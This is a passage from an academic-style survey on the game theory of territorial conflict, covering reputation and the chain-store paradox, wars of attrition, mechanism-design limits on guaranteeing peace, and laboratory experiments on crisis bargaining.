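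In Baliga and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, even when the defender cannot commit to a response in advance. So does detecting more attacks while remaining equally good at identifying the culprit. A defender is also better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough confidence to punish the attacker. The attacker escapes punishment either way, but detecting the attack also makes the defender less sure of the evidence against everyone else.

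### When both sides can misread each other

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study contests in which either side may turn hostile out of fear. Each player is either always hostile or peaceful, and a peaceful player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The players take turns moving first, and a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile.

Suppose each player initially sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is hostile, and one peaceful move in twenty looks hostile. Given the payoffs, a player moving first cooperates only if it puts the chance that the other is hostile below 47 per cent. Suppose also that both are peaceful, but the second player misreads the first player's opening move. The second player's estimate rises to 69 per cent, and it turns hostile. The first player doesn't know about the misreading, so it can tell only that either the second player is hostile or one of them has misread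 a peaceful move. Its estimate rises to 53 per cent, and it turns hostile too. From then on, each expects the other to act hostile even if it is peaceful, so neither learns anything more and the conflict never ends.

If both players had known about the misreading, the first would have understood why the second replied with hostility. It would have kept cooperating until the second player read one of its moves correctly, and peace would have returned. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that helping countries recognise each other's misperceptions may be one of the most important things international organisations do.

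Conflict comes and goes if players remember only the other side's latest move. They can't tell how a conflict began, but they know how many rounds there have been in which a misreading could have started it. After enough rounds, hostility is no longer strong evidence that the other player is hostile by nature, and a peaceful player tries cooperating again.

More accurate perception helps only modestly in this version. The players return to peace every 3 rounds with one misreading in twenty, but only every 12 rounds with one in a hundred, because apparent hostility is more alarming when mistakes are rare. The share of rounds in which a peaceful player seems hostile to the other therefore falls only from about 10 per cent to 6 per cent, and making misreadings another ten times rarer barely lowers it. With one misreading in a hundred, reducing the initial mistrust from 10 per cent to 5 per cent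 would lower the share to about 3 per cent.

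## Reputation, endurance and effort under private information

A defender may fight over a slice that isn't worth the fight so that others will think it is tough. Businesses and governments have long reasoned this way, but game theorists had trouble explaining why this would work against an encroacher that understands the defender's incentives.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten set out the difficulty in 1978. A chain store has branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the store can share the market or start a price war. Suppose the payoffs in each town are as follows.

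| | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival opens, store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival opens, store starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival opens. The rival in the second-last town knows that a price war there wouldn't change what happens in the last one, so it opens too. The same argument applies all the way back to the first town, so every rival opens and the store never fights. A real chain store, however, would surely fight early on to scare off the rest. The argument also covers a single encroacher that takes one slice after another.

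Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in a companion article, resolved the paradox by making the encroacher slightly unsure about the defender. Let r be the encroacher's estimate of the chance that the defender is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than give way even in the last round. A soft defender has the chain store's payoffs. Let b be what the encroacher gains from an unopposed slice, here 0.5, and suppose that a fight leaves it worse off by 1. Taking a slice is then worth b minus the chance of a fight, so the encroacher takes it only if that chance is below b. Kreps and Wilson work backwards from the end:

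- In the last round, only a tough defender fights, so the encroacher takes the slice if r is below b.
- With two rounds left, a soft defender that gives way reveals that it is soft and loses the last slice as well. But if soft defenders always fought, the encroacher would learn nothing from a fight. A soft defender therefore fights just often enough for a fight to raise r to exactly b, which leaves the encroacher undecided about the last slice. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then r/b, and this is below b only if r is below b².
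- Each additional round multiplies the threshold by b again. With n rounds left, the encroacher stays out if r is above bⁿ.

If the encroacher thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the defender is tough, it stays out as long as at least seven rounds remain, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008 and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016. In a game of 100 rounds, it leaves the first 94 slices alone, and a soft defender can expect a total payoff of 188 instead of nothing. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance would keep the encroacher out until fewer than ten rounds remained.

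With six rounds left, the encroacher finally takes a slice. A soft defender fights about 31 per cent of the time. If the defender fights, r rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and the encroacher may hesitate over the next slice. If the defender gives way, it loses everything that is left.

Slicing the prize more finely hurts the encroacher here, because the outcome depends on how many chances the defender has left to show that it is tough. An encroacher that cuts the same prize into 1,000 slices instead of 100 still gets at most the last six, and each is now worth a tenth as much. This comparison assumes that a fight over a smaller slice costs proportionally less. But Kreps and Wilson find that the encroacher also stays out early on when a fight costs the defender more than a slice is worth to it, provided enough rounds remain.

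The defender must be patient enough to care about later rounds. With the payoffs above, a soft defender with a discount factor below one-third concedes the first slice. The result also depends on the assumption that a single concession destroys the defender's reputation. This assumption favors the result, as Kreps and Wilson admit, because a defender will fight harder to keep a more fragile reputation.

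A reputation for toughness can matter even when all the encroachers know the defender is soft, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result from such a game by cleverly choosing which small doubt to assume. Their model shows that fighting for a reputation can be rational, but the accuracy of its prediction depends on correctly guessing what encroachers are unsure of.

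### Giving way to one rival in order to deter another

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, objects that fighting one rival uses up resources that the defender needs to deter the next. Suppose two encroachers decide in turn whether to keep paying the defender a tribute of 1.5. If one refuses, the defender can accept the refusal or fight, and fighting costs each side 1. Fighting recovers the tribute only if the defender is strong. Both encroachers think the defender is 80 per cent likely to be strong.

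If fighting doesn't exhaust the defender, chain-store logic applies. Even a weak defender would fight if the first encroacher refused to pay, losing 1 to keep receiving 1.5 from the second. Both encroachers foresee this and pay.

Now suppose that a strong defender that has fought once can recover only half the tribute the second time. It would lose 1 by fighting again and recover only 0.75, so it wouldn't fight, and the second encroacher could safely refuse. A strong defender that fights the first refusal therefore ends up with 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If it lets the first refusal go, it is still strong enough to fight the second. The second encroacher would rather pay 1.5 than run an 80 per cent risk of losing 2.5, so the defender ends up with 1.5. Because strong defenders give way to the first encroacher, weak ones can do so without revealing their weakness. Weak defenders stay hidden in the same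 way in Levine and Ohanian's model, where all defenders let a probe pass.

Appeasement deters the second encroacher only if it already thinks the defender is more likely to be strong than weak, while the chain store needed only a small chance of being tough. Treisman thinks defenders in international politics usually start with a strong reputation, since most people expect a state to resist an incursion into its own territory. His argument also applies when the defender knows exactly what each rival wants, whereas Powell's defender appeases because it doesn't know.

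Even Pericles, who warned against giving in to Sparta, told the Athenians to abandon their farmland to the Spartans. If they fought for it, they might not have enough troops left to stop their subject cities from revolting.

In Treisman's model, a concession in one dispute reveals little about what a defender would do in another with different stakes or costs. So if the stakes in Nicaragua were low, he doubts Ronald Reagan's claim that American credibility would collapse worldwide unless the Sandinistas were defeated. He finds more sense in Margaret Thatcher's warning that losing the Falklands might invite challenges over Gibraltar and Belize, because the stakes in all three places were similar.

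### When both sides have a reputation to protect

An encroacher may also want to look tough. Kreps and Wilson consider one that might be willing to take every slice even if the defender always fought. Two soft players may then fight each other for some time, each hoping the other will give way first.

With the chain store's payoffs and very short rounds, a 1 per cent chance that the defender is tough balances a 10 per cent chance that the encroacher is tough. The defender needs less of a reputation because it has more to gain relative to what it loses by fighting. If the chance of a tough encroacher is only 5 per cent, the encroacher backs down immediately half the time. Otherwise the fight continues, and either player, if soft, may give way at any moment.

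This happens only if both sides expect to meet again. If the defender faces a series of encroachers that each play once, a soft encroacher has little reason to pretend to be tough.

Kreps and Wilson point out that their game resembles the war of attrition, in which two players compete by waiting and the first to give up loses the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study animal conflicts.

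When each player in a war of attrition knows how much the other values the prize, the game can have an equilibrium in which the player who values it less is more likely to win. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, gives an example in which waiting costs each player 1 per unit of time and the prize is worth 5 to one player and 10 to the other. Each must quit at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and waiting. The player with the lower value therefore quits at a rate of 1/10 and the other at a rate of 1/5, so the player with the lower value wins two-thirds of the time.

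If players know only their own values, there is a more natural equilibrium in which those with higher values wait longer. Suppose the values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (Private costs of waiting would work the same way, because only the ratio of value to cost matters.) By the time a player with value v is about to quit, it has outlasted every opponent with a lower value. The chance that its opponent's value is within the next 0.01 is 0.01/(1 − v), so outlasting that group is worth 0.01v/(1 − v), and this is how much longer the player is willing to wait. Adding up these steps from zero gives a total waiting time of

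T(v) = −ln(1 − v) − v.

A player with a value of 0.5 gives up after 0.19 units of time, one with 0.8 after 0.81, and one with 0.95 after 2.05. The last player may spend more than twice what the prize is worth to it. It keeps waiting because it can't recover what it has already spent, and at each moment the chance of winning soon justifies a little more waiting.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that this is only one of infinitely many equilibria. In another, an encroacher with a value of 0.5 waits 0.29 units of time and a defender with the same value waits only 0.12. This encroacher outlasts every defender with a value below two-thirds, although the two sides differ only in what they expect of each other.

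Theorists usually get rid of the extra equilibria by assuming a small chance that a player will never quit. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, prove that this works only if there is an upper limit on how much a player might value the prize. They also describe Myatt's alternative, which is to set a deadline for the contest. When the deadline is very distant, the side that appears weaker gives up at once.

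### Who concedes first

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) bring the idea of a player who never quits into bargaining. Suppose the encroacher and the defender each demand 60 per cent of a prize worth 1. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, which means it will never accept less. An ordinary player can concede at any time and take the remaining 0.4, or hold out in the hope of getting 0.6.

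If both discount the future at 10 per cent a year, delaying a payoff of 0.4 by a year reduces its value to a player by about 0.04. The player will wait only if the other side concedes at a rate of about 20 per cent a year, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The formula in Levin's 2006 notes on the model gives the same rate.

An immediate concession can't be certain. If it were, an encroacher that waited a moment would look stubborn and the defender would give in, so the encroacher would do better to wait. Instead, each side concedes at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and agreement takes two and a half years on average. An ordinary player expects no more than the 0.4 it could have had on the first day, so the delay wastes a fifth of the prize. After 23 years, any player still holding out must be stubborn.

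If the encroacher is more patient and discounts the future at only 5 per cent a year, the defender needs to concede at a rate of just 10 per cent a year to keep it waiting, while the encroacher still has to concede at 20 per cent. An encroacher that holds out therefore gains a reputation for stubbornness faster than the defender does. It would take the encroacher 23 years to prove it was stubborn, and the defender 46. But both must reach that point together, because an ordinary player stops waiting once it knows the other will never concede. The defender makes up the difference by conceding at the start with a probability of 90 per cent.

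The side that is less patient or less likely to be stubborn concedes first. A larger demand also weakens the player who makes it, because the other side gains less by conceding and so loses less by waiting.

If the chance of stubbornness is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the defender concedes immediately 99 per cent of the time. Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as stubbornness becomes very rare, if the players can choose among many possible demands. The players then divide the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so the encroacher in the example gets two-thirds. If offers are frequent, it doesn't matter who makes them, whereas in Fearon's 1996 game the side that makes the demands gets all the savings from peace.

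Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, applies the model to war, where vengeance or ethnic hatred may make a side inflexible. Either the weaker side concedes at the outset, or a war of attrition begins and lasts until news arrives from the battlefield. One side may then concede at once, or the war of attrition may start again with different odds.

### When either side can attack

In Abreu and Gul's model, the most determined player holds out longest because it has no other way to win. Reich's *Dynamic Screening* adds the option for each side to start a war at any time, and the most determined player is then the first to stop waiting.

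Suppose the prize is worth 1, waiting a week lowers a state's payoff by 0.05, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance of conceding during that week. For a state that expects to get 0.6 from a war, the chance of a concession is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04. That is less than the 0.05 it loses by waiting, so it attacks now. For a state that expects only 0.2 from a war, the chance is worth 0.08, so it waits.

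States that would rather concede than fight must consider the risk that the rival will attack first. If that risk is 5 per cent a week and a war would cost the state 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 more than conceding. If a war would cost it 2, waiting is worth 0.05 less than conceding, so the state concedes immediately. Moderately resolved states therefore negotiate longest.

In Fearon's account, bearing a cost can demonstrate resolve, but in Reich's model, a state that keeps bearing the cost of negotiating shows that it isn't eager for war. An encroacher could reasonably draw the same conclusion about a defender that protests a seizure month after month.

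Reich also assumes that leaders stake more of their reputation on the outcome as a crisis continues, so backing down hurts them more. If the crisis lasts long enough, neither side wants to concede or attack, and the dispute may stay unresolved forever.

### How hard to compete for a prize of unknown value

Two sides may also compete for a slice by spending money on lawyers, lobbyists or troops. In *Information in conflicts*, Wärneryd (2003) studies such a contest when only one side knows what the prize is worth. For example, an encroacher may have surveyed a stretch of seabed that the defender knows little about.

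The prize is worth v to both players. The informed player spends x and the uninformed player spends u, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total spending. The derivation below follows Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*.

The informed player wins with probability x/(x + u). Spending slightly more raises this probability at a rate of u/(x + u)², so it stops when

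vu/(x + u)² = 1, or x + u = √(uv).

The uninformed player has to choose one amount for every possible value. It stops when the average of vx/(x + u)² is 1. The informed player's rule means that v/(x + u)² equals 1/u, so the average of x/u must be 1. On average, then, both players spend the same amount. Averaging both sides of x + u = √(uv) gives 2u = √u × (average of √v), and therefore

√u = ½ × (average of √v).

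If the prize is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4, the average of √v is 1.5, so √u is 0.75 and u is 0.5625.

| Value of the prize | Uninformed player spends | Informed player spends | Uninformed player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 | 37.5% |

The uninformed player wins about 56 per cent of the time but earns only 0.5625 on average, compared with 0.8125 for the informed player, because it wins the low-value prize more often than the high-value one.

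The difference is larger when the prize is worth either 1 or 16. The uninformed player then spends about 1.78, and the informed player doesn't compete when the prize is worth 1. The uninformed player wins two-thirds of the contests but earns 1.39 on average, while the informed player earns 3.56. An uninformed defender could therefore keep most of the disputed slices but lose most of the valuable ones.

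In the example with values of 1 and 4, total spending averages 1.125 when only one player knows the value and 1.25 when both or neither do. The uninformed player spends as if the prize were worth 2.25, not the average of 2.5, because it is wary of spending too much on a low-value prize.

Each player still has a reason to find out the value. If neither knows it, each earns 0.625. If only one player learns it, that player earns 0.8125, and the other can then return to 0.625 by learning it too. Both will therefore investigate if doing so is easy enough, and they end up no better off than if neither had.

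The uninformed player's higher chance of winning depends on how spending affects who wins. Wärneryd (2013), in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information*, finds that both players win equally often if the prize always goes to the bigger spender.

The saving in total effort depends on what the players don't know. Suppose each player has its own value for the prize, equally likely to be 1 or 4, and knows only its own. Average total effort is then 1.025, the same as if each also knew the other's value.

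## When no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace

Each model so far specifies who moves first and what follows a refusal, and the risk of a fight often depends on those rules. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay object that a crisis, unlike an election, has no natural order of moves. Either side may make offers, call in a mediator, or attack after seeming to agree. They therefore ask what the best conceivable procedure could achieve, because if even that one leaves some risk of war, better diplomacy cannot remove it.

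### Studying every procedure at once

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which outcomes any set of rules could bring about, relies on a shortcut called the revelation principle. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain it roughly as follows. A go-between can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure, however many offers and threats it involves, by asking each player in confidence for its type, working out what that type would have done, and imposing the result. If a player could gain by lying to the go-between, it could also have gained by acting like another type in the original game, so the original game wouldn't have been in equilibrium. Proving that no procedure guarantees peace therefore only requires showing that no go-between can do so while giving both players a reason to be honest.

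Myerson and Satterthwaite applied this to a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an object. Suppose the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and any value within them can occur. Then no procedure that both would willingly join produces a sale in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises them.

If the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure is for both to name a price and split the difference if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 bids 0.55, so they miss a worthwhile sale. They trade 28 per cent of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 50 per cent of the time. Securing every worthwhile sale would require an average subsidy of one-sixth, which is as much as the buyer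 and seller together would gain on average.

The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014), Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption that extra money is always worth the same to a trader. They find that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' payoffs too strongly.

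*Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) shows that agreement can be impossible to guarantee even when there is always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Such a settlement might make peace seem easier to guarantee than trade, where some sales aren't worth making and the traders have to find out which. Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what information is private.

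### When only the costs of fighting are private

A split in proportion to strength avoids war here. Fey and Ramsay show that if a player's cost of war might be as low as zero, every procedure that always avoids war must give each type of encroacher an expected share of exactly p, its chance of winning, and each type of defender 1 − p. If resolute types got more, the others would act resolute too, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A player can therefore profit from its resolve only if the procedure carries some risk of war.

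This is why an encroacher may not want a peaceful procedure. In the earlier example, an encroacher that is 80 per cent sure of facing a soft defender gets 0.64 on average by grabbing 0.7 and risking a fight. A procedure that never leads to war can give it at most 0.6, because a soft defender can imitate a tough one, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no procedure would give it more than 0.64. A mediator could guarantee peace here, but the encroacher has no reason to call one in. Leventoğlu (2023), in *Bargaining power in crisis bargaining*, finds that when one side can write the rules, the likelihood of war depends on the nature of the private information.

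### When strength is private

Fey and Ramsay contrast two historical cases. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew roughly how well armed Germany was, but not how far Hitler would go. By 1973 nobody doubted that Israel would fight if attacked, but Egypt and Syria didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise war on two fronts. The second kind of uncertainty makes peace harder to guarantee.

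Suppose the encroacher and the defender are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. A strong side beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, two sides of equal strength each win half the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. On average, a strong side wins with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so its expected payoff from war is 0.6. A weak side's is 0.2.

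If strengths were public, two equally strong sides could split the resource evenly, and a strong side could take 0.8 of it against a weak one. Suppose instead that a mediator applies these splits based on the strengths the two sides report. A weak side that tells the truth gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.2 against a strong one, which averages 0.35. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.8 or 0.5, which averages 0.65, so every weak side claims to be strong.

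No other procedure can guarantee peace either, even with an impartial mediator and a binding treaty. A share of the prize is worth as much to a weak side as to a strong one, so if a procedure never led to war, weak sides would claim to be strong whenever that brought a larger expected share. Both types of encroacher must therefore expect the same share, and it must be at least 0.6, or the strong type would fight. The same is true of the defender, so the two shares would have to add up to at least 1.2, which is more than the whole prize of 1.

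If war costs each side c, the two shares must total at least 2 × (0.7 − c), which is no more than 1 once c reaches 0.2. A strong side then expects 0.5 from war, so an even split satisfies everyone. Fey and Ramsay prove that only the sum of the costs matters, and here it must be at least 0.4. If war costs the encroacher 0.1 and the defender 0.3, giving the encroacher 60% and the defender 40% keeps the peace.

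The proof also assumes that each side already knows its own strength. Before finding out, each would expect only 0.4 from war, so both would sign a treaty to share evenly. But a side that later found itself strong would want to break the treaty, so the treaty would have to be binding.

### How much war is unavoidable

Below the threshold, the risk of war is what keeps weak sides honest, because a weak side that ends up in a war does worse than a strong one. When war costs each side 0.1, the best procedure lets two strong sides fight every time. A strong side and a weak one fight half the time and otherwise split the prize 80–20, while two weak sides share it equally. A weak side then gets 0.3 on average whether it tells the truth or poses as strong. The overall risk of war is one half, and no procedure can lower it. Similar calculations for other costs give these results:

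| Cost of war to each side | Lowest possible risk of war | Average loss, both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0 |

Making war more destructive always lowers the risk of war here, but a small rise in destructiveness can increase expected damage. Raising the damage from 0.05 to 0.1 prevents a quarter of the wars but doubles the damage from each of the rest.

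In Bester and Wärneryd's model, war destroys a fraction of the prize instead of imposing a fixed loss. With the odds in the example, some bargaining procedure can guarantee peace once war would destroy about 29 per cent of the prize. As that fraction approaches zero, the risk of war rises to at least 75 per cent, the chance that at least one side is strong.

Bester and Wärneryd also find that guaranteeing peace is harder when each side is more likely to be weak. A strong side is then more confident of meeting a weak opponent, so it demands more. If each side had a three-quarters chance of being strong, a strong side would expect only 0.5 from war after subtracting its cost of 0.1, and an even split would be enough to keep the peace. Bester and Wärneryd connect this result with the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. However, their model takes armaments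 as given and leaves out the expense of acquiring them.

If only one side's strength is secret, the problem is smaller but doesn't disappear. In the earlier example, where only the defender knows whether its chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.1, Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives a risk of war of at least one-third.

In all these models, the only alternative to a deal is war. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds measures such as sanctions and limited air strikes. In one of its examples, a weak defender would get 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited response, while a strong one would get 0.2 and 0.3. Only the weak defender goes to war. The paper's real case is Israel, which discovered in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Israel used a secret electronic means of disabling Syria's air defences and destroyed the reactor in a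 single raid. In another of the paper's examples, the strong type ends up with a lower payoff than the weak one, which Fey and Ramsay proved impossible when war is the only alternative.

### What an outsider can do

In *Mechanism design goes to war*, Fey and Ramsay (2009) consider countries that can't sign binding contracts and may attack because of something they learn in the talks. This is a danger in the example when war costs each side 0.15. To reduce the risk of war to 20 per cent, a mediator must give a strong side 0.72 on average against a weak opponent. If the mediator proposed a 72–28 split each time, the strong side would realise that its opponent was weak and attack, since war against a weak opponent is worth 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

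Baliga and Sjöström explain that a mediator can avoid this problem by concealing some of what it hears. Here it could propose 75–25 in 88 per cent of the cases where a strong side faces a weak one, and an even split in the rest. When both sides are strong, it could propose an even split 20 per cent of the time and otherwise let the talks fail. A strong side offered half the prize would then infer a 37.5 per cent chance that its opponent is weak. At those odds, war is also worth exactly half the prize to it, so it accepts.

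Fey and Ramsay show that peace is no easier to guarantee when an outsider can fine sides for claiming to be strong. Such a fine hurts a strong side as much as a weak one, so any fine big enough to stop weak sides from posing as strong also makes the settlement worse for strong sides.

A subsidy from an outsider can guarantee peace. If war costs each side 0.1, an outsider could add 0.2 to a prize of 1 and give each side 0.6. But the best procedure without a subsidy loses only 0.1 on average, so the outsider would need its own reasons for wanting peace. Fey and Ramsay add that if war costs the two sides very little, the subsidy may have to be nearly as large as the prize.

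### Proving strength instead of claiming it

The impossibility result assumes that a side can say it is strong but can't prove it. Sometimes a side can prove its strength, for instance by letting inspectors count its missiles. In separate 1981 papers on sellers who can prove the quality of their goods, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how much private information this kind of proof can reveal.

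Suppose there are ten grades of strength. Sides at grade 10 gain by proving it. Silence then means grade 9 or lower, so sides at grade 9 prove theirs to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones. The same reasoning applies to grade 8 and so on down, until only the weakest stay silent, which reveals their grade too. Economists call this unravelling, and it removes the need to fight because everyone's strength becomes public. In the example with two types, unravelling takes one step. A strong side that proves its strength can get 0.8 from a weak opponent and 0.5 from a strong one, or 0.65 on average, which is better than the 0.6 it expects from war.

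Unravelling works only if everybody knows that a strong side can prove its strength. If half of strong sides have no proof, a third of silent sides are strong. A strong side without proof that faces a silent opponent expects about 0.67 from war, so bargaining still cannot guarantee peace between two silent sides.

The argument that strong defenders will reveal their strength also fails if disclosure would destroy that strength. Baliga and Sjöström mention weapons and war plans that are less useful once an enemy knows about them, and rebels whose government would cut off their funding if it learned the source. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1, so a defender with a secret 90 per cent chance of winning can get 0.8 by fighting. If revealing its plan would lower that chance to 60 per cent, and the two sides then shared the savings from peace equally, it would get only 0.6, so it does better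 to keep the plan secret and fight. It will reveal the plan only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1. Otherwise strong defenders stay silent too, and an opponent can no longer infer weakness from silence.

A trusted inspector could help by confirming that the defender is strong without saying why. This wouldn't be enough if knowing only that the defender is strong let the enemy prepare. A country may also prefer to refuse inspections and leave others guessing. Baliga and Sjöström point out that an unarmed country invites exploitation and a well-armed one alarms its neighbours, so ambiguity can deter enemies without provoking a country that only wants security.

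### When each deal covers only one slice

A series of deals over single slices is itself a procedure for dividing the whole prize, so the impossibility result also applies to it if any fight would be over the whole prize. Two strong sides that each expect 0.6 from war may settle several slices peacefully, but no series of small deals can guarantee lasting peace.

If the costs of fighting are the only private information and strength stays constant, the sides can divide every slice in proportion to strength. All types accept the same terms, so neither side learns anything it could use in the next round. When a deal does reveal something, the danger depends on what it reveals. Fey and colleagues contrast a defender with a tenant. A tenant who accepts a high rent shows that they value the home highly, so the landlord can raise the rent, whereas a defender that accepts a loss shows only that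 it dislikes fighting, which gives the encroacher no reason to demand more.

When strength is private information, separate deals make honesty harder to sustain. In the best procedure for a single deal, a weak side gains nothing by posing as strong. But if another slice will be negotiated next year, a side that admits weakness now can expect worse terms then, so it would rather pose as strong. To prevent this, the procedure must give weak sides more now, guarantee them lenient terms later, or involve more fighting. The guarantee has to be binding, because breaking it would have the same effect as a sudden shift in power.

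Disclosure also becomes less attractive. Suppose the defender's chance of winning would fall by 0.08 if it revealed its plan. If the talks could settle the whole dispute, it would reveal the plan and get 0.82 instead of 0.8. But if they cover only a slice worth 0.05, it keeps the plan secret, because revealing it would gain at most 0.05 and lower its chance of winning by 0.08 in every later dispute over the rest.

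## What laboratory experiments and historical cases show

An experimenter can decide what each player knows, which nobody can do in a real dispute, but the players are mostly students playing for a few dollars. Historical cases have real stakes, but historians have to infer what each government believed at the time.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested the commitment problem in a game without hidden strengths or costs. In each round, the encroacher offered the defender a share of a prize worth 1. If the defender refused, both lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who would receive the whole prize from then on. Both players knew that the encroacher's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent in every later one. Half of the 72 students played games in which each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading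 to another. For the other half, the chance was 30 per cent.

In the longer games, the defender should refuse any first offer. These games last 3.33 rounds on average, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to the defender. Even if the encroacher offered the entire prize in the first round, the defender would get only 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.56 by accepting, because a fight in the second round would be worth just 0.8. In the shorter games, the coming shift matters less, and the defender should accept any offer of 0.73 or more.

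Each student played eleven opponents, then played them all again. The first time through, defenders refused 54 per cent of first-round offers in the longer games and 55 per cent in the shorter ones. The second time, they refused 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that could still be due to chance. The difference was much clearer for offers of at least 0.7, of which defenders refused 61 per cent in the longer games and 35 per cent in the shorter ones.

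So the predicted effect appeared as players gained experience, but behaviour stayed far from the refusal rates of 100 per cent and zero that the theory predicts. In the shorter games, encroachers caused much of the unpredicted fighting by offering too little. Their average offer rose from 0.56 to 0.63 but never reached 0.73, and a defender is better off refusing 0.63. In the longer games, many defenders accepted generous offers they should have refused.

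Tingley also ran the longer game with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games made higher offers and seemed somewhat more likely to refuse the offers they received, though the second difference could be due to chance. He expects experienced decision-makers to come closer to the theory than novices do. That may be right, but few governments deal with enough rising rivals to gain that experience.

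### Learning too little from a concession

In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) had 96 students play a game in which one player chose whether to challenge the other, who could concede or resist. A challenger who met resistance then chose whether to fight or back down. Each student privately knew a number, zero on average, that raised or lowered their own payoff from a fight. After the opponent's move, students estimated the opponent's number and earned more for a closer guess.

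In some sessions a challenger lost 0.3 by backing down, and in others only 0.1. When the loss is 0.1, everyone should challenge, even players with low numbers, so a challenge should reveal nothing about a player's number. When the loss is 0.3, players with low numbers should not challenge. The table compares the true average of the opponents' numbers with the average estimate.

| Opponent's move | True, loss of 0.3 | Estimate, loss of 0.3 | True, loss of 0.1 | Estimate, loss of 0.1 |
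|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Conceded | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

Defenders correctly took a challenge more seriously when backing down carried a large penalty. But players underestimated how strongly a concession signaled reluctance to fight. A third of the estimates after a concession were exactly zero, as if the challenger had learned nothing from it.

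An encroacher that reasoned like this would grow bolder more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. However, a concession ended the game, so the challenger had no further decision in which to use its estimate. Tingley and Wang found that beliefs followed the theory best when a player still had a choice to make, so encroachers deciding whether to take another slice might think harder about their estimates.

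Governments also decide in groups. In *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) ran a similar crisis game with teams of different sizes and different voting rules. Behaviour again departed from perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### When fairness is the secret

Most early experiments gave little support to Coase's conjecture that a seller who can't commit to a price will quickly sell cheaply. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, report that opening prices in a 1995 experiment by Rapoport, Erev and Zwick rose with the players' patience, when under the conjecture they should have fallen. In 2000 Reynolds doubted that any experimental design would produce results consistent with the conjecture.

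Fanning and Kloosterman suspected that players in these experiments also didn't know how much their opponents cared about fairness. Some people turn down lopsided deals even when this leaves them poorer. A seller who resents giving a rich buyer a bargain may refuse to cut the price, and other sellers can profit by imitating that seller.

The experiment was therefore designed so that the only thing players didn't know about each other was how much they cared about fairness. It put 236 students at the University of Virginia in pairs, and each pair divided 100 chips. In one version, a refusal reduced the value of the chips by 5 per cent and led to a new offer. In the other, the ultimatum game, a refusal left both players with nothing. For some pairs, each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the other player, so splitting the money equally meant giving away 75 chips.

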